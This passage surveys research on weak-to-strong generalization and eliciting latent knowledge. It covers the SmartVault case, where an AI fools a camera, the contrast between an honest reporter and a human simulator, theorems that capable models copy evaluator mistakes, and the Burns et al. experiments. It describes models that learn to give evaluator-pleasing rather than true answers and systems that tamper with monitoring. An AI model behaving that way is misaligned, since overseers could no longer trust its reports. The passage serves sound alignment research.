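Training time is one such limit. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the final layer. The supervisor is small but optimally trained on the truth, so all its errors come from its size, and the student is infinitely wide. Before training, the student's error is 1 on the paper's scale. If training never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor, including its errors. If training stops in between, the student's error can be far lower than the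 supervisor's, because the student learns broad patterns first and the supervisor's mistakes lie mostly in finer ones.

They also show that the student's error never falls below the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01. For simple targets, stopping training at the right time brings the student's error within a constant factor of that limit. Targets that mix broad and fine patterns can need a different stopping time for each, and the gain is then smaller. Because the right stopping time depends on the target, it is hard to choose without true labels to check against.

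Students can also benefit from having too little data. The usual explanations assume that the student has some advantage, such as a larger network or earlier stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes all such advantages. In its first setting, student and supervisor are linear models with the same inputs and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform the supervisor if the number of labels it receives falls within a certain range.

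Suppose the true weights on two inputs are 10 and 0, and a supervisor trained on noisy data has learned 10.5 and 2. The squared errors in its weights add up to 4.25. A student trained on a few of the supervisor's labels might learn the first weight and leave the second near zero, reducing the total to about 0.25. With many more labels it would learn both of the supervisor's weights, including their errors, and with too few it would learn neither.

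Whether such a range exists and how wide it is depend on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary. In some cases any number of labels below the number of inputs works, and in others the useful range splits in two. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the supervisor, the number of features or the number of labels, whichever was smaller, determined how much of the supervisor's error passed to the student. If there were fewer features than labels, extra labels did no harm. The models are linear, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which, beyond some point, more labels from a weak supervisor also eliminated the student's gain.

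These results fit the proof by Friedl and colleagues that a model with the best possible score must copy an evaluator's learnable mistakes. A student that is more accurate than a perfectly consistent supervisor has an imperfect score on the supervisor's labels. It keeps its advantage only while some limit stops it from copying the supervisor fully, and more training or more labels can remove that limit.

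### Errors that survive

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a student's error in linear regression into three parts. The first comes from a mismatch between the student's features and the supervisor's, the second is noise inherited from the supervisor's training, and the third arises in the student's own training. Ordinary training filters the inherited noise because the student learns some directions quickly and barely learns others, but even perfect filtering would not remove the error from the mismatch.

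However, a student can sometimes learn a feature that its supervisor cannot detect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses images that contain an easy feature, a hard one or both. For a dog, the easy feature might be the face and the hard one the tail. The supervisor can use only faces, so it does no better than chance on pictures that show just a tail. When a picture shows both, the supervisor uses the face to label it correctly. The student, a more flexible network, trains on these correctly labelled pictures and learns the tail as well, so it can later recognise a dog from the tail alone.

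This requires enough pictures that show both features. If faces and tails rarely appear together, the labels carry almost no information about tails. With plenty of data, the student's error on new pictures can fall nearly to zero early in training, while the student still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the disagreements disappeared, the error climbed back to roughly the supervisor's level.

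Biased examples cause a different problem. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and fail on the minority of pictures in which a cow stands on sand. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) let ηₗ be the share of such minority pictures in the supervisor's training data and ηᵤ their share of the pictures it labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always beats the supervisor, given enough labels. If they differ, the student may not beat the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (ηᵤ − ηₗ)² grows.

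A developer who tries to remove the bias by giving the student a balanced set of pictures may therefore get a worse student. If the supervisor learned from a set with 5% minority pictures, a student set with 5% may be a better choice than one with 50%. The theory covers only linear models, but experiments on several image collections agreed with it. Using the same minority share in both sets guarantees that the student is more accurate than its supervisor, but not that it is unbiased.

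Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges have common misconceptions about some piece of information, a formula built from their decisions will misuse it too.

### A worked case

Suppose that house prices in a town have a standard deviation of $100,000. An appraiser adds $20,000 for a new kitchen, which half the houses have and which buyers there ignore. The appraiser is also off by about $30,000 in either direction, depending on the day. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the daily error adds 900 to the appraiser's average squared error. The kitchen bonus adds 400 on half the houses, or 200 on average, for a total of 1,100.

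We now train models on a large number of these appraisals. We assume that a formula can express the true price exactly and that having a new kitchen is unrelated to everything else about a house.

| Model | Misfit to the appraisals | Error against true prices |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises every appraisal | 0 | 1,100 |
| Formula that includes the kitchen | 900 | 200 |
| Formula without the kitchen | 1,000 | 100 |
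| Same price for every house | 11,000 | 10,100 |

The formula that includes the kitchen averages out the daily error and keeps the bonus. The formula without the kitchen spreads the bonus over all houses, so it overvalues each one by $10,000. In the first three rows, misfit and error add up to the appraiser's 1,100, as the misfit result predicts when ε is zero. The last row doesn't add up to 1,100 because no single price comes close to the truth.

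A developer who picks the model that best predicts new appraisals will choose the formula that includes the kitchen, although its error is twice that of the formula without it. Leaving the kitchen out would help less if new kitchens were mostly in large houses, because the formula would then attribute part of the kitchen bonus to floor area. Hiring more appraisers reduces only the daily error. If all of them like new kitchens equally, the average of five appraisers has an error of 380, and adding more cannot bring it below 200.

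## Thought experiment and proof: why correct training labels do not settle what is learned

In the house-price example, the appraiser's fondness for new kitchens made the labels wrong, and a model could learn that fondness along with the prices. Suppose instead that every training label is correct. A model that reports the truth and a model that predicts the evaluator then get the same score, because they give the same answers in training. They can still differ later, on a question the evaluator would get wrong, and training included no such questions.

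### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues built their 2021 report around an imaginary case of this kind, the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The system relies on a predictor, a model that receives the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches through many sequences of actions, rates the predicted videos as people would rate them, and carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

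Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only how the result will look. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, looks as good as one that stops the thief. More cameras would make such tricks harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra cameras, because a more sophisticated system might find a plan that fools every one.

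The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, though, because it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second model that takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the reporter answers no while the video shows a diamond, people can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

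To train the reporter, developers need questions with known answers. They let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone can tell. People label these cases confidently and, we assume for the sake of argument, without mistakes. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

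### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on others. Anyone who observes some of the variables can calculate probabilities for the rest.

The predictor and the people use different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

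They want the reporter to be the direct translator. It takes the predictor's conclusions about what occupies each point, finds the point with the diamond, and checks which of the person's categories that point falls under. If the diamond is in the robber's bag, the answer is no, whatever the camera shows.

The human simulator takes only the earlier video, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from these and gives that as its answer. It does not use the predictor's other conclusions about the theft.

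Both reporters face the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Case | Camera shows | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a quiet night | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: an open theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a photo of the diamond visibly taped over the lens | Obvious fake | No | No | No |
| Later: a false picture that nobody could detect | Diamond | No | No | Yes |

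The reporters score equally well on every training case. If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing by asking it questions, because the search will again favour plans that fool the camera.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real models do not reason with tidy networks, but they defend the simplification by their research method, which they describe as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training, and a "breaker" looks for a possible world in which it produces a bad reporter. One coherent case is enough to defeat a proposal, however unlikely. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives the related reason that he wants to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard.

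The standard is strict because the method is meant to keep working however capable models become. This strictness also means that the SmartVault case shows only that training on correct labels could produce a human simulator, not how often real training would.

### Harder questions and a better simulator

Developers could respond by training on cases that would fool an ordinary observer. They could ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to trick colleagues, and then supply the true labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives a wrong answer and loses points, while the direct translator answers correctly.

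This defeats only a reporter that copies people's limited reasoning. Christiano and colleagues also describe a stronger one, which keeps the person's concepts and assumptions but draws the best conclusions it can from them. This stronger reporter checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. It misses the operator's trick only if the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also fails, so the two reporters are tied again.

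The improved simulator uses human knowledge better than any person could, rather than copying human thinking, but it fails on what that knowledge does not cover. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, using a physical effect in its transistors that no person understands. The predictor might have learned this effect from data, but even perfect reasoning from human assumptions would miss it.

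Developers could next use AI assistants to teach people more science before they label anything. The simulator would then reason with this added knowledge, and the same argument would apply again. It stops applying only if assisted people can learn everything the predictor has learned using similar resources. Christiano and colleagues doubt that they always can. For instance, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why.

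The same difficulty came up in a public contest early the following year. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Some entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth. The reply was that it might instead extrapolate to an evaluator more careful than any in the series but still fallible.

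This reply is weaker than it may appear, because each improvement in the labels shrinks the set of questions on which the simulator fails. A developer who needs answers only to moderately hard questions might be satisfied. It shows only that harder labels cannot guarantee honest answers to questions that the best available evaluator cannot judge correctly.

### How many wrong labels honesty could survive

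Systematic errors in the labels break the tie in favour of the simulator, because it can copy them. If only the score mattered, a single predictable error would be enough for training to select the simulator.

But training never depends on the score alone, because every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to pick one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues argue that a method biased towards honesty when the labels are perfect would also tolerate some small rate of labelling error.

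Their own training formula shows why. It adds a penalty, multiplied by a strength λ, to the reporter's average loss on the questions. Let Δ be the simulator's penalty minus the translator's. Suppose each wrong label costs the translator one point and the simulator copies them all, and let ε be the share of labels that are wrong. Training then favours the translator when

ε < λΔ.

With λ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, training favors the translator as long as fewer than 0.2% of the labels contain predictable errors. If Δ is zero or negative, even perfect labels give the translator no advantage.

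Christiano and colleagues therefore work on the bias before the errors. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had discussed a similar problem earlier, gave more weight to errors. In his view, the best predictor of the labels people enter will always have to model those people. He and Christiano's group describe the same failure but disagree about which part to work on first. Starting with the bias makes practical sense because nobody can say how accurate the labels must be before knowing how large the margin is.

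They offer some rough figures. If a method could learn the honest reporter from 10,000 examples, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable, because the training set would probably contain no errors. If it needed a billion examples, the rate would have to be around one in a billion. They consider that level achievable with enough care and with help in spotting mistakes. Ordinary labelling makes far more errors. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, 40% of the labels are wrong.

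Changing what counts as an error can reduce the damage. Exact imitation gives the simulator an advantage whenever a labeller makes an arbitrary choice, including a guess or a choice of wording. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the reporter's answer with an alternative. The reporter loses one point if a person finds its answer unambiguously worse than the alternative, and nothing otherwise.

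Suppose a labeller can't tell whether a shadow in the video is a robber, and guesses that it is. A reporter trained to match the label does better in training if it predicts the guess. Under the new rule, neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly worse, so the guess has no effect on training.

The rule is too forgiving in some cases. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance did badly, but it's debatable whether 10% was an unambiguously worse answer than 90%. Christiano and colleagues think developers could handle this by drawing many samples from the model instead of judging a single stated probability.

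The rule also does not remove confident mistakes, which are the kind a successful deception produces. One proposal is to train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong. If the labeller becomes unsure, they make no judgment and the case is left out of training. Developers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour on disputed cases, then check or discard them. Both proposals assume that the remaining errors are rare enough to stand out, but if most people share a misconception, the labels that reflect it will look normal.

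### Penalties that a simulator can avoid

If the labels are correct, what the model learns depends entirely on Δ. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the human simulator that developers could penalise without also penalising the direct translator.

One candidate is reliance on late stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor produces last, while the translator needs only the facts about the diamond, which the predictor works out earlier. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has established the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person will believe.

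The penalty would therefore count all the computation used to produce the predictor variables that the reporter reads. It would also count the reporter's own computation, since a reporter could otherwise read only the earliest variables and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

Christiano and colleagues defeat this penalty by changing the order of events. A robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Immediately after the tampering, it's certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A bad reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut saves time on some training cases without causing errors there, the penalty favors it. The reporter will then miss thefts that follow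 this kind of tampering, which it was meant to detect.

Another candidate is inconsistency between answers to different inputs. Each of the simulator's answers may look plausible alone, but many together may form a strange pattern.

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example with a set of cases in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault succeeds in 1% of these cases, and in another 1% its actions tamper with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe. When the vault repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, because it has learned that this access can corrupt the camera. People see nothing special in it and still assume 1%.

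In these cases, the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. When it does, the simulator assigns equal probability to the two explanations a person would consider, a successful defence and tampering. Overall, it reports a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence implies. A developer could penalise the simulator's departure from independence.

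However, a bad reporter could learn to hide the pattern. It could start with the simulator's answers, search for correlations that a checker would find suspicious, and adjust the answers until those correlations disappear. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, and getting it from the predictor could take a great deal of computation. But a smaller model might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, a reporter could run a model only twice the size of the human one many times and still use less computation than the translator.

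This counterexample requires more luck than the robber counterexample, since a suitable intermediate model must exist and the adjustments must pass every check. Christiano and colleagues say that the argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage.

Another contest entrant proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose that, in a series of robberies, the robber raises a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The translator's answer stays the same, while the simulator's flips from "stolen" to "safe" the first time the camera misses the screen going up. The Alignment Research Center replied that a small change inside the predictor need not correspond to a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting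 the word "not" is a small change with a large effect, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers abruptly.

### Two theorems about evaluators

The SmartVault argument relies on examples, which leaves open whether a better idea would avoid the problems they show. Friedl and colleagues replaced part of the argument with proofs, using causal influence diagrams.

In a causal influence diagram, circles represent facts about the world, squares represent decisions and diamonds represent the score. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows what that fact or score depends on, and an arrow into a square shows what information is available to the model for that decision.

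In their example about code, Y is again the truth about a snippet, E is the engineer's verdict, D is the model's answer, and U is the score. Arrows run from D and E to U, but not from Y to U. For ordinary snippets, an arrow also runs from Y to E, because the engineer can tell whether the code works. For snippets with very subtle bugs, that arrow disappears, and the engineer has to guess from whatever is visible.

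Friedl and colleagues treat such changes as distributional shifts, meaning changes in how some of the variables behave. They call a model "robustly capable" if it achieves the highest possible expected score under every shift being considered.

The paper's Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. On a question with a learnable mistake, the highest-scoring answer is the evaluator's expected verdict, and a robustly capable model gives that answer. But an earlier result shows that capable models with enough information know the truth, so the model believes something other than what it answers.

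The proof shows somewhat less than the word "simulator" suggests. The detailed version of the theorem requires the model to be capable only on the training distributions, and the proof shows a dishonest answer only where a mistake is learnable. A model could learn that the engineer passes any snippet with a confident comment, copy that habit, and answer truthfully about everything else. It would get the best possible score in training and could still be honest about subtle bugs that training never included.

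Theorem 5.2 considers an evaluator that makes no mistakes on any training distribution but would make some on another. If the training method does not distinguish between models that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers are best for both goals, so a model that always pursues the second earns a perfect training score. An indifferent method can therefore select this model, which will then give the engineer's mistaken verdict on the subtle bugs.

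Suppose a training set contains 10,000 snippets whose bugs the engineer can always find. An honest model and a simulator of the engineer both score 10,000. Now suppose both models see 500 new snippets with bugs that they can detect but the engineer misses. The honest model reports all 500 bugs, and the simulator reports none. If the engineer scored these snippets, the honest model would get 0 and the simulator 500. Adding them to the training set with the engineer's labels would therefore make training favor the dishonest simulator, as in Theorem 5.1, instead of leaving it uncertain which model is learned, as in Theorem 5.2.

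### How much the theorems assume

Theorem 5.1 requires the model to earn every available point. If an engineer makes 10 learnable mistakes in 10,000 labels, a perfectly honest model scores 99.9%. Most developers would be very happy with that model, but it does not meet the theorem's definition of robustly capable. Student models that outperform weaker supervisors fall outside the theorem for the same reason, and experiments have measured how many of their supervisors' errors they copy.

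Theorem 5.2 depends less on perfect optimisation. If an honest model and a simulator both fall slightly short of the best score, correct labels still give no reason to prefer one over the other.

The second theorem instead depends mainly on indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two models if it may output either, "for all the developers know", so the premise is partly about the developers' ignorance. Even if a method produced honest models every time, for reasons nobody had identified, the theorem would still imply that it may produce a simulator. The theorem gives no probability, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether the risk is 90% or one in a million.

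The theorem covers only indifferent strategies, though Friedl and colleagues also summarise their result more broadly, as ruling out any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour and is certain to produce honesty. Their definition of a training strategy includes the learning algorithm, which can favour one of two models that behave identically in training. The proof therefore rules out only a guarantee of honesty that rests on the scores alone. To guarantee honesty, a developer must either show that the learning method favours honest models or find correct labels for questions that the evaluator gets wrong.

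The latter option leads back to the improved simulator. Suppose a team of specialists labels the 500 subtle snippets correctly. A model that imitates the engineer now loses points, but one that imitates the specialists doesn't. If there are bugs the specialists would miss, the theorem applies again with the specialists as the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the world share one set of variables. The model therefore has a variable for any Y it is asked about, and its honest answer is the most probable value of that variable. They acknowledge that this leaves out the mismatch between human concepts and a model's own. In some ways, the assumption makes their result more striking, since a simulator can emerge even when the model's concepts don't need to be translated into human ones.

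The same assumption weakens any attempt to combine the theorem with the SmartVault argument. Christiano and colleagues expect honesty to be hard to learn largely because translation may be complicated. If the model already has a variable for whether the code works, an honest reporter only has to read it. A learning method that favours simple rules might then favour honesty, and Theorem 5.2 does not rule this out.

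Theorem 5.1 can also infer what a capable model believes only if the model's answer affects its score directly, and not through anything else that influences the score. This restriction suits a model that classifies finished snippets, but not one whose answers persuade the engineer, because persuasion gives the model a way to raise its score that the diagram leaves out.

### Whether honesty is the simpler rule

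Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so correct labels might be enough in practice if answering honestly is simpler than predicting what someone else would say.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post responding to the report by Christiano and colleagues, argues that figuring out the answer is in one sense a simpler objective than predicting what people think. Suppose a model learns directly from questions and correct answers, with no predictor attached. It could reason its way to the answer, or it could reason as a person would and then report what that person would say. The second rule contains the same reasoning plus an extra step. "Predict what people think" sounds simpler only because it's a short phrase for a complicated process. The post concludes that figuring out the answer is simpler if the labels are perfect, but that the more human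 biases they contain, the more attractive the alternative becomes.

The post doesn't regard this as a solution, because a model that learned to reason only from questions people can answer may answer honestly and still be unable to answer harder ones. The post therefore adds a predictor, which learns from sensor data and is not limited to what people can label. The reporter can then extract answers from the predictor, or it can ignore most of the predictor and reason from the video by itself. Either kind of reporter could have the objective of answering correctly, but the post argues that reasoning from the video may be the simpler structure when the predictor is very large and uses unfamiliar concepts.

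A reporter that does its own reasoning can fail without selecting answers for anyone's approval. It gives the wrong answer because it doesn't use what the predictor has computed. The system as a whole still fails to report information it contains, so the owner of the diamond is no better off.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Christiano, compares the complexity of the two rules more formally. It describes a model that has a description of the world, draws logical conclusions from it, and then turns a conclusion into an answer. The honest version of the last step translates conclusions into ordinary language. The mimicking version searches for a conclusion of the form "a person would give answer A to question Q" and outputs A. It doesn't have to process the question's meaning, because it can treat the question as a string of characters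 that a person would respond to.

Let K be the number of bits needed to specify a step, and W the model's description of the world. A preference for simplicity favours honesty if

K(honest step | W) < K(mimicking step | W).

The bar means that each step can reuse anything in W. Without W, mimicry is much shorter, because honest translation has to specify how language relates to the world. But if W describes a world that includes people, it must already contain a lot of information about what their words mean. Suppose honest translation takes 5,000 bits from scratch and mimicry takes 500. If honest translation can reuse 4,600 bits from W, it needs only 400 more, which makes it simpler than mimicry.

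According to the post, reuse would very plausibly make up the difference, but it might not in two situations. If W describes people only as collections of neurons, it may contain no usable account of language. And if W describes how people connect words to the world, including their mistakes, the version with the mistakes is the easiest to reuse, and an honest step built from it would behave just like the mimicking one.

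Christiano and colleagues have a more general reply that applies whether or not the predictor models people. The human simulator's complexity depends on the complexity of human knowledge, which stays the same as predictors grow. The direct translator's complexity also depends on the predictor. If the predictor becomes large enough and its concepts differ enough from human ones, the direct translator may become more complex than the human simulator.

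The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules, illustrates this. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The human simulator needs a list of these objects and their behavior, while the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If an object consists of a million cells, its pattern may take a very long description, but its behavior can still be described as briefly as a small object's, for example as "moves sideways at speed two".

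The example shows that honesty can be the more complex rule even when the predictor's own laws are extremely simple, but not that it usually is. Christiano and colleagues concede that a related example, in which a predictor uses ever lower levels of physics, is not very realistic and that the descent couldn't continue indefinitely.

Another hope is that honesty might be simplest while a predictor is small, and then persist as the predictor grows. Entrants in the contest proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and requiring each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. The Alignment Research Center describes this as close to a common view among machine learning researchers, who expect a system trained to be honest early to need only small updates to stay honest.

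The counterexample is a predictor that learns a new way to predict. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking moving objects and later begin to track individual cells, using both methods for a time. The direct translator would need an entirely new part for the cells, even while cell tracking had little influence on the predictions. If human simulation is simpler, training might add human simulation for the new method and keep direct translation for the old one. The reporter would then answer honestly or not depending on how the predictor represented a particular fact.

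The outcome therefore depends on how closely a model's concepts resemble human ones, and how that resemblance changes as models improve. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought large language models might mostly use familiar concepts that researchers had not yet identified. They also thought some of the models' reasoning might have no short explanation in human terms, and that the share of such reasoning might grow as models surpass human abilities.

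## Experiments with weaker models as the evaluator

Measuring how often a real model copies its evaluator takes an experiment with a fallible evaluator and a correct answer key. But nobody has that key for questions too hard for people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided this problem by using a small language model as the evaluator. A small model gets many questions wrong that people can answer, so the researchers could train a larger model on its verdicts and count the mistakes the larger model copied.

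The OpenAI researchers' largest model was GPT-4, then the company's best. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but later experiments still follow the same design.

### How much of the gap a student closes

The researchers split a dataset in two. They train the supervisor on correct answers to one half, and it then labels the other half. The student, a larger model, trains on those labels as if they were correct. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct answers instead, to find out how well it can do the task with good labels. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

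(student − supervisor) / (correctly trained student − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on new questions. A student recovers 100% of the gap if it matches the correctly trained copy and 0% if it reproduces its supervisor's answers, including every mistake.

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that correctly named the main object in 56.6% of photographs. The student used DINO, a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student reached 74.9% accuracy when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore closed 7.6 points, or 41.5%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels.

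A weaker DINO student scored 63.7% when trained on correct labels and 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's, so it recovered about 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. It closed more of its gap than the stronger student did but was still 3.5 points less accurate. The share recovered depends on how much bad labels lower a particular student's accuracy, so a high value doesn't mean the student is good.

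Burns and colleagues ran most of their experiments on language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training computation differed by up to a factor of ten million. They tested the models on 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, common sense and ethics, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
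|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination. The chess result is less encouraging than it looks in the table, because the larger models were already good at chess. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training.

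Reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, gave the worst results. The "correct" labels in that experiment were people's preferences, so the experiment measures how much of human judgement is preserved when a small model imitates it. It can't detect mistakes that the people made.

Since chess students did well across small gaps and badly across large ones, the researchers tried to cross a large gap in steps. The supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labelled puzzles for a larger one, and so on. This helped in chess, made little difference on language tasks and made none in reward modelling. *Trust Functions* (2026), whose method also filters the labels at each step, reports that such chains beat direct training as students get larger.

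For reward modelling, recovery rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when the student practised predicting the text of both answers in each comparison before it saw any preferences, without learning which answer people had liked. This was perhaps because the practice made the relevant differences between answers more prominent to the model.

### Signs of copying

A student that outperforms its supervisor can't have copied it completely, but it may still have copied a good deal. Burns and colleagues found two signs of such copying.

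When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell during training, well before it had gone through the data once. Since these students hadn't seen any example twice, they must have been learning general habits of the supervisor that also applied to new questions, rather than memorising repeated examples as in ordinary overfitting.

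Stopping training at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 in reward modelling. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which a real developer in this position wouldn't have. On the language tasks, stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels was highest gained only about a third of those 15 points.

The other sign of copying was how often the student and supervisor agreed. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. If a student agrees on 80, at least 10 of the agreements must be on questions the supervisor got wrong. In all three kinds of task, agreement was high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Some shared mistakes will be on questions that were too hard for both models, so agreement alone overstates the copying.

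Burns and colleagues found that, on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did. This is surprising because a larger model should be able to predict more of its supervisor's errors, so one would expect it to copy more of them.

The larger students also matched the labels less well overall, even though their training rewarded only that. The proof by Friedl and colleagues covers only models with the best possible score, so it doesn't apply to these students.

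Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for large models to learn a small model's errors from limited data. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, explains this difficulty in terms of evidence and priors. On this account, the small model's labels are better evidence for its rules of thumb than for the truth, but the large model starts with a strong prior towards the truth. Enough labels would therefore eventually overcome that prior.

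### Rewarding the student's own confidence

If a large student often knows better than its labels, training could encourage it to say so. Burns and colleagues did this with what they called an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

f is the student's probability for yes and w is the supervisor's. h is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. CE(f, w) is cross-entropy, the average logarithmic loss of f when the label is yes with probability w. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. This is the same as training the student towards a single target:

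(1 − α) · w + α · h

Suppose the supervisor gives 30% for yes and the student gives 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement. If the student had started at 20%, the target would have been 7.5%. The formula strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, so it helps only if the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree.

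α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student some time to learn from the labels what the task is. The researchers also set the cut-off for rounding so that half of each batch counted as yes. That uses outside knowledge, since their datasets contained equal numbers of yeses and noes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. Their accuracy also fell less late in training. For small students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. An analysis by Xu and colleagues offers some theoretical support for the method, suggesting that more decisive student predictions make it easier to surpass a supervisor under this kind of loss.

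EleutherAI's replication, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student, gave a less clear result. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.135). This is only weak evidence against the original result, because the original curves also show little effect for models of about these sizes.

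Several standard ways of keeping a model from fitting bad labels didn't help in the original study. These included limiting the size of the weights, restricting training to a small change in the model, and using a loss function designed for noisy labels. Adding random noise to the labels made students match their supervisors less closely but didn't make them more accurate. The students were already poor at copying, which may be why making it harder didn't help.

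### Equal accuracy, different errors

All of these students learned from the kinds of errors that small language models make. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors fixed. These tests are smaller than the main experiments, but they are the most directly relevant to when a model copies its evaluator.

The first test used science questions that a mid-sized model had converted into lists of numerical features. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features. The student was the same kind of classifier but used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. For comparison, the researchers made labels with the same accuracy as the supervisors' by flipping correct answers at random. They also made a set by adding random flips to one supervisor's verdicts.

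| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Fully reproducible | Student barely improves on the supervisor and agrees with it far more often than the supervisor is right |
| Random, equally many | Student is much more accurate than the labels |
| Reproducible errors plus random flips | Student is about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |

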